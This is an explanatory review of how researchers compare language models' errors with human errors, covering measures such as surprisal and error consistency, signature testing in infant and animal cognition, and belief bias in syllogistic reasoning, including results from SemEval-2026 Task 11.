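# Human-like error patterns in language models and what they show about underlying processes

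## What is being compared, and how language models are measured

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage will continue. Psychologists now give them the same experiments they give people, and the models often go wrong in the same places. In one problem from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), some coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it is not on the stove, and 79% of people chose that answer. When the problem mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly. Language models' answers also changed with such swaps, and the model studied most closely, a version of Google's Gemma 4, reacted even more strongly than people did. Across 96 such problems, its scores correlated moderately with people's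 scores (0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match).

A shared mistake like this can be more informative than a shared success. Suppose two pupils sit a test of ten questions. If both get everything right, the examiner learns little from their agreement, because every sound method leads to the same ten answers. If each gets three wrong, there are 120 possible sets of three, so pupils who made mistakes at random would miss the same three only once in 120 times. A match therefore needs an explanation. The pupils may have learnt the same faulty method, the three questions may be ones that nearly everybody gets wrong, or one pupil may have copied from the other.

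Two systems can have the same overall score but make quite different errors. The comparison between people and models therefore focuses on the error pattern, meaning which items a system consistently gets wrong and in which direction.

### What a language model is

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token on the list, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In Preposterous Universe's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), a podcast interview, the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "I like to have my coffee with sugar and". A good model gives a high probability to "cream" or "milk" and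 a very low one to "cement".

The scores come from a neural network, a stack of layers that pass lists of numbers from one to the next. These numbers, called activations, change with every new text. Each layer multiplies them by other numbers, called weights (or parameters), which stay fixed once training is over. During training, a computer runs the network over an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and after each guess it adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would have given the actual next token a higher probability. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that people learn by interacting with the world and with each other, under biological limits, while a model typically learns from a large and static collection of text.

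A network that has gone through only this first stage is called a base model. It only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training the base model further on examples of requests with good replies, and often on judgements of which of two replies is better. Chat products use these models. A reasoning model has had further training that leads it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

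Results can depend on whether a researcher tests a base model or an instruction-tuned one. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compares both kinds with people on repetition priming, the benefit of having encountered an item before. Repetition helped base models strongly, regardless of the gap between the two encounters. Instruction-tuned models got a weaker and less regular benefit that mostly shrank as the gap grew, and in some of them repetition after a long gap caused interference. People also benefited, but their reaction times depended on the gap and they showed no interference, so neither kind of model matched them on every point.

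### What researchers measure

Researchers usually measure people's accuracy, reaction time and reading time, and ask them for ratings, such as how acceptable a sentence sounds or how typical a robin is of birds. They can record other things from a model.

The simplest measure of a language model's behavior is the answer it writes. A researcher gives the model the instructions that a human participant would get and records its response. Because the program running the model can pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, asking the same question many times produces a spread of answers, which the researcher can compare with the spread across a group of people.

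Or one can skip the answer and read the probabilities themselves. The most common form is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. If a model gives "cream" a probability of 1/8 in the coffee sentence, the surprisal of "cream" is 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with a probability of one in a million has a surprisal of about 20 bits. When a word consists of several tokens, their probabilities multiply, so their surprisals add. For example, if the first token has a probability of 1/4 and the second has a probability of 1/2, the word's surprisal is 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

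For a question with two options, researchers often take the logit of the right option minus the logit of the wrong one. The result is positive when the model favours the right answer, and its size shows how strongly. Studdiford and Lupyan also used a version of the stove problem with soup on the table, which 31% of people got right. An older Gemma model scored −30 on it. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the model rated "warmer" about ten trillion times as likely as "colder". Both results count as failures, but 31% is the share of people who answered correctly, while −30 measures how strongly one model favoured the wrong answer on one problem. The measures also differ in the priming experiment, where people's reaction times fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds with repetition and the models' results were log-probabilities. *Automatic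 or Controlled?* therefore compares only the direction and shape of the effects.

Researchers can also record the activations inside the network, or, with a reasoning model, count how many tokens it writes before it answers.

### The assumption that links the two

None of these model measures is a human measure, so every comparison rests on an assumption about how one corresponds to the other. Shah and colleagues call it a linking hypothesis, and they warn that a strong fit under one such hypothesis may weaken or vanish under another. The common pairings are these:

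| Measured in the model | Set beside, in people | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Accuracy, choices, ratings | The model is doing the task that people did |
| Log-probabilities | Reading times, reaction times, judgements of sentences | What the model finds improbable is what people find hard or odd |
| Hidden activations | Ratings of similarity or typicality, speed of comparison | Things that people treat as alike have similar activations |
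| Length of reasoning | Reaction time, effort | Problems that need more tokens need more human work |

Sampled answers can be unreliable, although they look like the safest of the four measures because model and participant respond to the same question. Small changes in wording or layout can shift a model's answers, some models lean towards "yes" whatever the question, and some write an explanation when the experiment calls for a choice. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared probabilities read directly from the model with the judgements it gave when asked about a word or a sentence. They concluded that the judgements cannot replace the probabilities. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but Studdiford and Lupyan still cite this work as a reason for reading logits directly, because a model may have trouble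 with a question's form even when it can handle the content.

The link between surprisal and reading time is the most widely used. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) used articles and short stories that people had read one word at a time, pressing a key to bring up the next word, which gave a reading time for each word. They started with a statistical formula that predicts those times from baseline predictors, added a language model's word-by-word predictability, and measured how much this improved the fit. The improvement is the model's score as a stand-in for a reader. However, two models can give quite different surprisals for the same word, and both may draw on a memory for earlier text that no reader has.

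Researchers who use activations must make many choices. A network has dozens of layers, and two words may be close together in one layer but far apart in another. Researchers can represent the category "bird" by the activations for the word itself or by an average over robins, sparrows and penguins. Shah and colleagues note that each such choice can change the result substantially, and nothing guarantees in advance that the chosen distance has any psychological meaning.

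Studdiford and Lupyan found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote longer reasoning before answering problems that fewer people got right. This is suggestive, but the written steps are not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that a model's answer may be determined before it writes the first step, or that the steps may omit what actually influenced the answer.

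Raw response times are a poor way to compare models with people, because a model's time mostly reflects the computers running it. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models completed ten psychology experiments through a web browser. On most tasks they took up to ten times as long as people, largely because they had to process a picture of the screen before each response. A fairer test is whether a model, like a person, is slower on hard trials than on easy ones within a single session. Only 30 of 217 such tests matched the human result.

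### Open and closed models

Several of these measures need access that a model's owner may not allow. Companies sell most of the strongest models as a service that returns text, and they often withhold the probabilities and activations. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the network and read every number in it.

The stove study covers 46 models. The researchers had logits for the 42 open models, but they could reach the other four only through an online service, so for those they recorded just whether the correct option appeared in the first five tokens of the answer. The largest open model had 33 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Many studies also use smaller models because they are open, so most of what is known about the internals of models that make human-like errors comes from systems much less capable than the best ones, and it may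 not hold for the best ones.

### Looking inside the network

Much of this internal work concerns attention heads, which are small units within a layer. At each position in the text, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and carries information forward according to those weights. A word like "it" can then receive information from the noun it stands for.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict some fact, such as whether a noun is plural. Studdiford and Lupyan fitted probes to predict how many people would solve a given problem, testing each one on a problem left out of the fitting. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

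Researchers test whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing those activations and seeing whether the output changes. This is called causal intervention. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as "The painting is North of Ali" and "The painting is South of Ali", then copy one component's activations from the second run into the first. If the answer shifts, the component carried information about the difference that the model used. In ablation, they switch a component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and see what gets worse. Because any damage can make a model worse, careful researchers also switch off randomly chosen components for comparison. In steering, they push the model's answers in a chosen direction by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations while it runs. These numbers are often the average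 difference between the model's activations on two kinds of text.

### Three readings of a shared error

The examiner's three explanations all have counterparts for language models. The shared-process explanation is that people and models make similar errors because they compute the answer in a similar way. Studdiford and Lupyan take this view of everyday reasoning, which they regard as pattern matching in both. The shared-problem explanation is that different processes can produce similar errors because they have adapted to the same task, or to the same statistics of the world and of language. The imitation explanation is that models make human-like errors because they reproduce human answers and habits recorded in text. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) list descriptions of models associated with imitation, including "language mimic"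 and "a blurry version of the Web", and treat the matter as an open controversy. The correct explanation may differ from one error to another.

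## How psychologists infer a mental process from its errors

Psychologists cannot watch an infant or an animal think, so they infer its mental processes from its behaviour. Several different processes can produce the same behaviour (the many-to-one problem), so psychologists have to choose between rival explanations.

Two systems can produce the same outputs and still work differently. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) illustrates this with two programs that sort lists. Quicksort picks one item, divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, then does the same to each part. Mergesort sorts the two halves of the list separately and combines them. Both return the same sorted list, so nobody who saw only the lists could tell which program had run.

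The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse who in the 1900s appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recounts how his owner was unknowingly giving him subtle cues to the right answer. A horse that can add and a horse that watches people closely will both get an ordinary sum right, but they will make mistakes in different situations. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions to which they did not know the answer, and in other trials he blocked the horse's view of the questioner. Hans mostly failed. Neither change made the sums harder, so a horse that could add should still have answered correctly.

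Pfungst learned more from those failures than anyone had learned from the correct answers. Researchers more commonly just check whether an animal can solve a problem, a method the biologist Alex Taylor calls success-testing. In *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* (2015), he complained that a century of it had produced much debate and little progress. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) recommends looking for errors, biases and other patterns in how animals and machines handle information. A signature is a pattern that one proposed process predicts and its rivals do not. A signature limit is a point at which a process breaks down in a characteristic way.

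### Infants, monkeys and hidden food

Infants can tell which of two containers holds more food, even when they cannot see inside. *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More* (Feigenson, Carey and Hauser, 2002) tested two accounts of how infants do this.

On the first account, infants store each amount as a single rough magnitude, like the length of a line. The roughness grows with the amount, so whether infants can tell two amounts apart depends on the ratio between the amounts (Weber's law). Choosing between 2 and 4 should then be as easy as choosing between 1 and 2. On the second account, infants keep a separate record, called an object file, for each object, and can keep only three or four at once. The ratio should then make no difference, and infants should fail whenever one container holds more objects than they have records for.

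The researchers showed crackers to infants of 10 and 12 months, dropped the crackers one at a time into two tall containers, and let each infant crawl to one container. Each infant had a single trial, so none could learn from an earlier trial.

| Crackers in the two containers | Larger divided by smaller | Infants who chose the larger number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 26 of 32 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 26 of 32 |
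| 3 and 4 | 1.33 | 13 of 28 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 8 of 16 |
| 3 and 6 | 2 | 6 of 16 |

The infants' failures with 2 and 4 and with 3 and 6 help distinguish the accounts, because infants had managed the same ratio with 1 and 2 and a harder one with 2 and 3. Their failure with 3 and 4 doesn't help, because that is also the hardest ratio. Rhesus monkeys had shown a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with apple slices, choosing correctly between 3 and 4 but failing with 4 and 8, and even with 3 and 8.

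The researchers also tested two other explanations. One was that infants want no more than three crackers, but when the crackers lay in full view on trays, 13 of 16 infants chose six over three. The other was that the longer displays bored or confused the infants. When the researchers repeated the choice between one and two crackers with twice as much movement, 12 of 16 infants still chose correctly, though this result falls slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

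The limit showed what kind of record the infants kept, but not what they compared. In a further test, 12 of 16 infants preferred one huge cracker to two small ones with half its area combined. They were evidently comparing the total amount of food, using records that included each cracker's size.

Feigenson and colleagues also point out that infants can use rough magnitudes in other situations, since six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16. A signature therefore identifies the process at work in a particular task, but it does not show that the infant, or any other system, has only that process. The same limit can also appear in adults. Feigenson and Carey (2003) put it at about three for adults following several moving objects at once.

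### Mistakes about who is who

The second case is about how people keep track of what others believe. In the standard test, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a drawer, and his mother moves it to a cupboard without his knowing. Children then say where he will look for it. From the age of four they say the drawer, but three-year-olds say the cupboard, even though they look at the drawer first.

Low and Watts (2013), in *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, compare three explanations of this mismatch. The first is that even infants fully understand belief, but young children find spoken answers hard because they have to hold back the true location and select a response. The second is that the children's eye movements reflect a rule about behaviour, that people search for a thing where they last saw it. The third is that people have two systems for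 reading minds, a slow one that handles beliefs and a fast one that handles something simpler.

*How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) describes a simpler process that might let someone track beliefs without understanding what a belief is. An animal that avoids foul-smelling food will avoid many poisons, though it has no idea what a poison is. In the same way, someone could track many beliefs by tracking "registrations". A registration links a person, an object and the place where that person last encountered the object. Maxi registers the chocolate in the drawer, so he will act as if it were there.

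Registration cannot capture what someone believes when they mistake one thing for two. Lois Lane can believe that Superman is in the sky without believing that Clark Kent is, because she does not know that they are the same man. A registration links her to the man himself, under whatever name, so if she registers Superman in the sky, she also registers Clark Kent there. Tracking only registrations would therefore not explain why she looks for Clark somewhere else. This signature limit follows from the logic of the proposed process.

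Low and Watts tested it with a film in which an actor always reaches for blue toys. A toy dog, blue on one side and red on the other, moves from the left box to the right box with its blue side facing him. In the right box, where only the viewer can see it, the dog turns around and shows both sides. It then returns to the left box with its red side facing the actor, so he has reason to think that a red dog has come out and a blue one is still in the right box. Two windows light up to signal that he is about to reach, and for 1.75 seconds a camera records where the viewer looks. The experimenter then asks which box he will choose. A second film tests an ordinary mistake about location.

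If young children fully understand belief, they should look to the correct side in both films. If gaze instead follows registrations, both children and adults should look to the correct side in the film about location and the wrong side in the film about identity. Low and Watts found this second pattern in the glances of three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults, while participants' considered spoken answers were much more flexible. The adult result is the most telling because adults know that a toy can have two sides, so ignorance cannot explain where they looked.

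These results call for caution because the groups had only 16, 16 and 20 members, and several laboratories have since had trouble repeating findings about belief that rely on where people look in anticipation. The two films also do not test the behaviour-rule explanation, because it makes no particular prediction about them. Butterfill and Apperly concede that a sufficiently elaborate set of rules could predict any behaviour, so they propose other tests, such as looking for interference. For example, rules about behaviour alone do not readily explain why adults are slower and less accurate at judging how many objects they can see when an onlooker who is irrelevant to the task sees a different number.

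An experiment can also seem to test a limit without doing so. Scott and Baillargeon reported that 18-month-olds understood an adult's mistake about which of two toy penguins she was facing. Only one of the penguins came apart, and both were always present. Butterfill and Apperly reply that the infants might only have assumed that the adult was reasoning about kinds of penguin, and would infer from seeing one kind that the covered penguin was the other kind. An infant who assumes this passes the test without understanding mistaken identity.

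### How much one error is worth

The penguin experiment was weak because both explanations led one to expect the same result. The strength of such evidence can be written as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | explanation A) ÷ P(result | explanation B)

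As an illustration, suppose a language model makes a human-like error, and the only two explanations considered, a shared process and imitation, seemed equally likely beforehand. If the error has a probability of 0.9 under a shared process and 0.8 under imitation, the ratio of the two is 1.125, and the probability of a shared process rises from 0.50 to only 0.53. If the probability under imitation were 0.1 instead, the ratio would be 9 and the probability of a shared process would rise to 0.90. It would take 19 independent errors of the first kind to provide as much evidence as one of the second.

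The absence of an error is also evidence. In the first example, if the model did not make the error, the probability of a shared process would fall to 0.33, because the probability of not making it is 0.1 under a shared process and 0.2 under imitation. The absence of the error would therefore change the probability of a shared process more than its presence would.

The infants' results are a rough example of strong evidence. With 1 and 2 crackers, 81% of infants chose the larger number. Suppose that infants who compared ratios would do equally well with 2 and 4, while infants who had run out of records would choose at random. In fact, 8 of 16 infants chose the larger number with 2 and 4. The probability of that result is about 0.004 if infants compare ratios and 0.20 if they run out of records, so it favours separate records by a factor of about 50.

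Infants and monkeys could not have copied the object-file limit from written descriptions of it. With language models, however, imitation is a serious rival explanation for almost any human error that people have described often enough in writing. Famous errors are therefore likely to resemble the first example, while errors that few people have noticed, or that appear only in fine detail, are more likely to resemble the second.

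### Measuring whether errors fall on the same items

Simply counting the items on which two systems agree is misleading, because two systems that are usually right will agree on most items by chance. Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with a measure that they call error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two judges, to whether each answer is right or wrong:

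kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two systems are each right on 80% of items and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 78%, kappa is (0.78 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.31. In a test of 100 items, both would then fail on the same 9 items, compared with 4 expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, 1 means the two systems fail on exactly the same items, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different ones.

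In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues used the measure on people and on neural networks that recognise objects in pictures. Some of the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, two people had an average kappa of 0.33. Kappa was only 0.07 between a person and a standard network, and no higher between a person and a network modelled on the primate visual system. The two networks had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, so they shared an error pattern that was hardly related to the human one. Networks trained later on far more images have come closer to people.

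Kappa for two people shows how much agreement to expect from systems that presumably work in similar ways. Even this falls well short of 1, because people's attention wanders and they guess. A difference in accuracy also limits kappa. If one system is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, they can agree on at most 80% of items, and kappa cannot exceed 0.55. Kappa also depends only on whether each answer was right or wrong, so a person who calls a picture of a cat a dog and a network that calls it a clock count as agreeing.

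Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Some pictures are so blurred or ambiguous that almost any method would get them wrong, so a kappa above zero may mean only that the same items were hard for both systems (the shared-problem explanation).

### Performance and competence

An error may also come from the test itself. Dogs did badly in early studies of their ability to keep track of a hidden object. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Researchers concluded that dogs couldn't track hidden objects. As Voudouris and colleagues explain, later work showed that the dogs were following the container rather than the reward, and tests without this distraction suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

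The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons between people and machines need to distinguish performance, which is what a system does in a particular test, from competence, which is what it knows or is able to do. A system can fail a test because it lacks the competence or because something prevents it from showing that competence. Those who think that infants understand belief make the same argument when they say that three-year-olds fail the Maxi test because answering in words is hard for them.

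For language models, the obstacle can be the way they receive text. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of arithmetic with long numbers, which models often got wrong. A model receives a common number such as 100 as a single token, but it receives a long number as several chunks, which may be split at inconvenient places. When researchers reduced this problem, performance rose sharply. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank argue more broadly that every way of questioning a model adds its own demands, which can hide an ability, especially in smaller models.

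The distinction matters as much for shared errors as for failures. A three-year-old and a small model might both fail a question about beliefs, the child because it cannot hold back the true location and the model because it handles the answer format badly. Their scores would match, but we could not infer from this how either of them represents beliefs. The infant experiment controlled for this kind of problem by placing the crackers in full view, which kept the choice the same but removed the need to remember. Experiments on models need similar controls.

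People respond faster when more of the dots in a moving display travel in the same direction. In *CogArena*, Fernandez and colleagues report that no model showed this effect in any of the 21 sessions that could reveal it. The software is probably the reason, because it gave the models a single screenshot of each display, so they could not see the dots move.

### Capacities and biases

Fernandez and colleagues divide the human patterns they look for into capacities and biases. A capacity is a pattern that the best strategy for the task would also produce. A bias is a pattern that departs from the best strategy, or a preference where no strategy counts as best.

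One of their tasks, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, involves both a capacity and a bias. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns more in any single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the opponent always copies the model's previous move, so the most profitable plan is to cooperate in every round except the last. Cooperating after the opponent has cooperated is therefore a capacity. People also tend to answer a defection with a defection, which is a bias because the best plan is to return to cooperation at once.

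A system that lacks a capacity must do worse at the task. For instance, a forager should stay longer at one patch of food when the next is harder to reach, and one that ignores this collects less food. None of the 32 sessions that could show this pattern did, which is a plain failure. But a system that lacks a bias may do as well as people, or better. Any process that does the task well will show the capacities, so sharing them with people is weak evidence of a shared process. Skill at the task does not explain a shared bias, though imitation might.

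The models reproduced capacities in 31% of the cases where the data allowed a test, and biases in 66%. The higher rate for biases is limited evidence of human-like error, because the benchmark has only six biases, compared with 33 capacities, and four of the six are moral preferences, such as saving more people rather than fewer. People state these preferences constantly in writing, and few would call them errors. The main comparison also covers four inexpensive models, whose behaviour was unstable. Of 139 pairings of a model with a pattern, 60 passed the test in some sessions and failed it in others. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched human patterns more often, but it did each task only once.

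## Belief bias and content effects in logical reasoning

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true, and this depends only on the argument's form. Whether the conclusion is plausible depends on what the world is like. An argument can have either property without the other. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give examples much like these:

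| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. All robins are birds. So all robins have feathers. | All mammals can walk. All whales are mammals. So all whales can walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. All roses need water. So all roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. All mice need oxygen. So all mice are insects. |

The two invalid arguments have the same form. Many things that need water are not flowers, so the premises don't prove that roses are flowers. The same mistake is much easier to notice in the argument about mice because its conclusion is false.

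In psychology, a content effect occurs when people reason better or worse because of what a problem is about, even though its logical form stays the same. The best-known content effect is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable.

### How people reason

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people to judge whether syllogisms were valid. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker. Belief therefore misleads people mostly into accepting invalid arguments.

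Content also matters in a task that Peter Wason published in 1968. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test whether the rule is true. The right answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. Turning over the 3 is pointless, because the rule allows any letter on its other side. Even mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians get the problem right less than half the time.

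People do far better when the rule is familiar. Suppose each card stands for a person in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Many more people realize they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

### The first comparison with language models

Lampinen and colleagues posted their study in 2022 with results from models only, gave people the same problems in 2023, and published the combined work in 2024. They wrote new problems in the style of the classic ones because the originals might have been in the models' training data. In the main experiment, 625 people each answered one problem of each of three kinds. Another 360 people did only the Wason task, with a bonus of 50 pence for a correct answer. The five models were GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and four from Google: Chinchilla,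 Flan-PaLM 2 and two sizes of PaLM 2. The researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to each possible answer.

The easiest problems were comparisons. Participants completed a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." by choosing whether seas are smaller or bigger than puddles. People and models mostly got these right, and the researchers detected no content effect on accuracy in either.

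Content affected how people and all five models judged syllogisms. They were more accurate when belief and logic supported the same answer, mainly because they tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions. In people and three of the models, the bias was also asymmetric in the way Evans and colleagues had described. The other two models, Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2, answered largely according to content, whether or not the argument was valid.

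The researchers also replaced the meaningful words with invented ones, such as "kleegs" and "feps", so that beliefs about the content could not affect the answers. People still made mistakes and were slightly biased towards answering "valid". GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla were so strongly biased towards "valid" that the form of the argument made little difference to their answers. Evidently, these two models were poor at the logic itself and relied on belief when the words were meaningful.

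People's and models' accuracy on individual syllogisms was also correlated, even after the researchers controlled for whether each syllogism was believable, unbelievable or nonsense. Otherwise, the correlation would mostly have restated the content effect. The match is real but weak, as the published test statistics convert to correlations of about 0.26 for syllogisms and 0.12 for comparisons. Models also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer, though this relationship was weaker than the one for syllogism accuracy.

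The models resembled people least on the Wason task. The task required choosing exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six, and people did not do significantly better than that overall. The models did better and, like people, were generally more accurate on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. But their mistakes differed. People often picked the two cards named in the rule, the equivalent of D and 3. Models made this mistake less often, and more often picked a card that the rule does not apply to, the equivalent of F, along with one of the numbers. This difference is uncertain because the researchers had adjusted the models' scores for how probable each answer was in general, and without that adjustment some models' errors looked more human.

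The problems were new, so the models could not have been repeating memorised answers. They could still have picked up from people's writing a general habit of accepting believable conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest a shared-problem explanation. Most conclusions people meet are believable and true, so favouring believable conclusions usually helps people to be right and helps a model to predict text.

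Some errors on syllogisms have nothing to do with belief. "Some artists are bakers" and "Some bakers are artists" state the same fact, so the order of the terms should not matter. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) reports that Eisape and colleagues (2024) found that even the largest PaLM 2 models were sensitive to this order. A full comparison of error patterns therefore has to cover mistakes about structure as well as content.

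### Measuring the bias

Newer models have kept the bias when they have to answer at once. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families, built by Alibaba and Google. They used 1,280 syllogisms made from ten sets of related words, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines", and kept 30% for the final test. Their content effect score, CE, is half the sum of two gaps in accuracy:

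CE = ½ [(valid plausible − valid implausible) + (invalid implausible − invalid plausible)]

Answering directly, Qwen2.5-32B was right on 100.00% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and 60.92% of those with implausible ones. On invalid arguments, it was right on 98.04% of those with implausible conclusions and 67.50% of those with plausible ones. The score is therefore:

CE = ½ [(1.0000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = ½ (0.3908 + 0.3054) = 0.348

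With the logic held fixed, the model was about 35 percentage points more likely to answer "valid" when the conclusion was plausible. A score of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means that it decides every answer. A general tendency to answer "invalid" does not affect the score if it is equally strong for plausible and implausible conclusions, because it cancels out in each gap between the two.

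The models' errors also differed from people's. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted 32.5% of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions and wrongly rejected 39.1% of the valid arguments with implausible ones. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 9.2% and 39.1%. People mainly make the first kind of error. The models shared the direction of the human bias but not this asymmetry, although they did not judge the same arguments as the 1983 participants.

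When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the content effect (CE) fell to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B. Bertolazzi and colleagues report that it fell from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, though their published accuracies give 0.018 rather than 0.014. The drop was statistically significant across the ten models.

### Belief bias or a habit of answering "invalid"

In a study first posted in December 2025, Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They call a problem congruent when logic and belief favour the same answer, and incongruent when they conflict. They measure bias as accuracy on congruent problems minus accuracy on incongruent ones. Bias averaged 10.8 percentage points and was positive for 12 of the 14 models. The strongest models had almost no bias, at 0.8 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 1.4 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning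 model, had a bias of 28 points.

The mix of problems explains this result, even though it looks like evidence that reasoning does not always remove belief bias. Half of the syllogisms used invented words, and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 congruent problems were invalid, while 58 of the 78 incongruent problems were valid. A model that answers "invalid" too readily will do well on congruent problems and badly on incongruent ones, even if believability has no effect on its answers.

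Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking had exactly this habit. It recognised only 42.8% of the valid arguments and almost never accepted an invalid one. If it had behaved this way regardless of content, it would have scored about 87% on congruent problems and 57% on incongruent ones, a gap of 30 points. Its actual gap was 28, so there is no sign of belief bias. The same calculation changes the picture for other models:

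| Model | Reported bias (points) | Bias expected from verdict habits alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | 43 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B has the largest reported bias, but most of it comes from rejecting nearly everything. Gemma 3 27B appears to have a reversed bias because it accepts too much. After correcting for this, its answers favor believable conclusions by about 11 points, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's. The same correction lowers the average across all 14 models from 10.8 points to about 4. That probably underestimates the bias for meaningful arguments, since half of the problems use invented words, and belief cannot help or hinder on those.

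### SemEval-2026 Task 11

In a public competition in early 2026 aimed at reducing the content effect, teams had to build systems that judge validity regardless of plausibility. The competition was part of SemEval, a recurring series in language processing. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. One of the four subtasks used English syllogisms, and another added irrelevant premises that the system had to identify. The other two repeated these tasks in 12 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, although the training examples were all in English.

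The ranking combined accuracy with a content effect measured in percentage points:

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A perfect system scores 100. This content effect differs from the CE score of Bertolazzi and colleagues, which averages the gaps between plausible and implausible arguments with the gaps between valid and invalid ones. A tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid" therefore raises the CE score. The CE score also uses only the size of each gap, so gaps that arise by chance add up instead of canceling out.

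Akinfaderin and Diallo's entry shows how misleading this can be. They used language models to translate each argument into formal notation, then used Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, to check whether it was valid. Z3 has no beliefs about the world, yet the content effect was still 26.28 points when every verdict came from Z3. The models made translation mistakes, and a mistranslated valid argument usually becomes invalid, so the system accepted only about half of the valid arguments while rejecting nearly all of the invalid ones. Applying Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula to the system's accuracies gives a CE of about −0.02, or practically no bias.

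Chance is the other problem. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out what an unbiased system should score. If it is right with probability *a* on every argument, and each of the four types has *N* test items, the expected content effect is approximately:

200 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ πN)

The English test had 191 items, or about 48 of each type. An unbiased system with 98% accuracy should therefore show a content effect of about 2.3 points by chance, enough to bring its score below 45. Only four of the submissions to this subtask had a larger content effect than chance readily produced in simulations.

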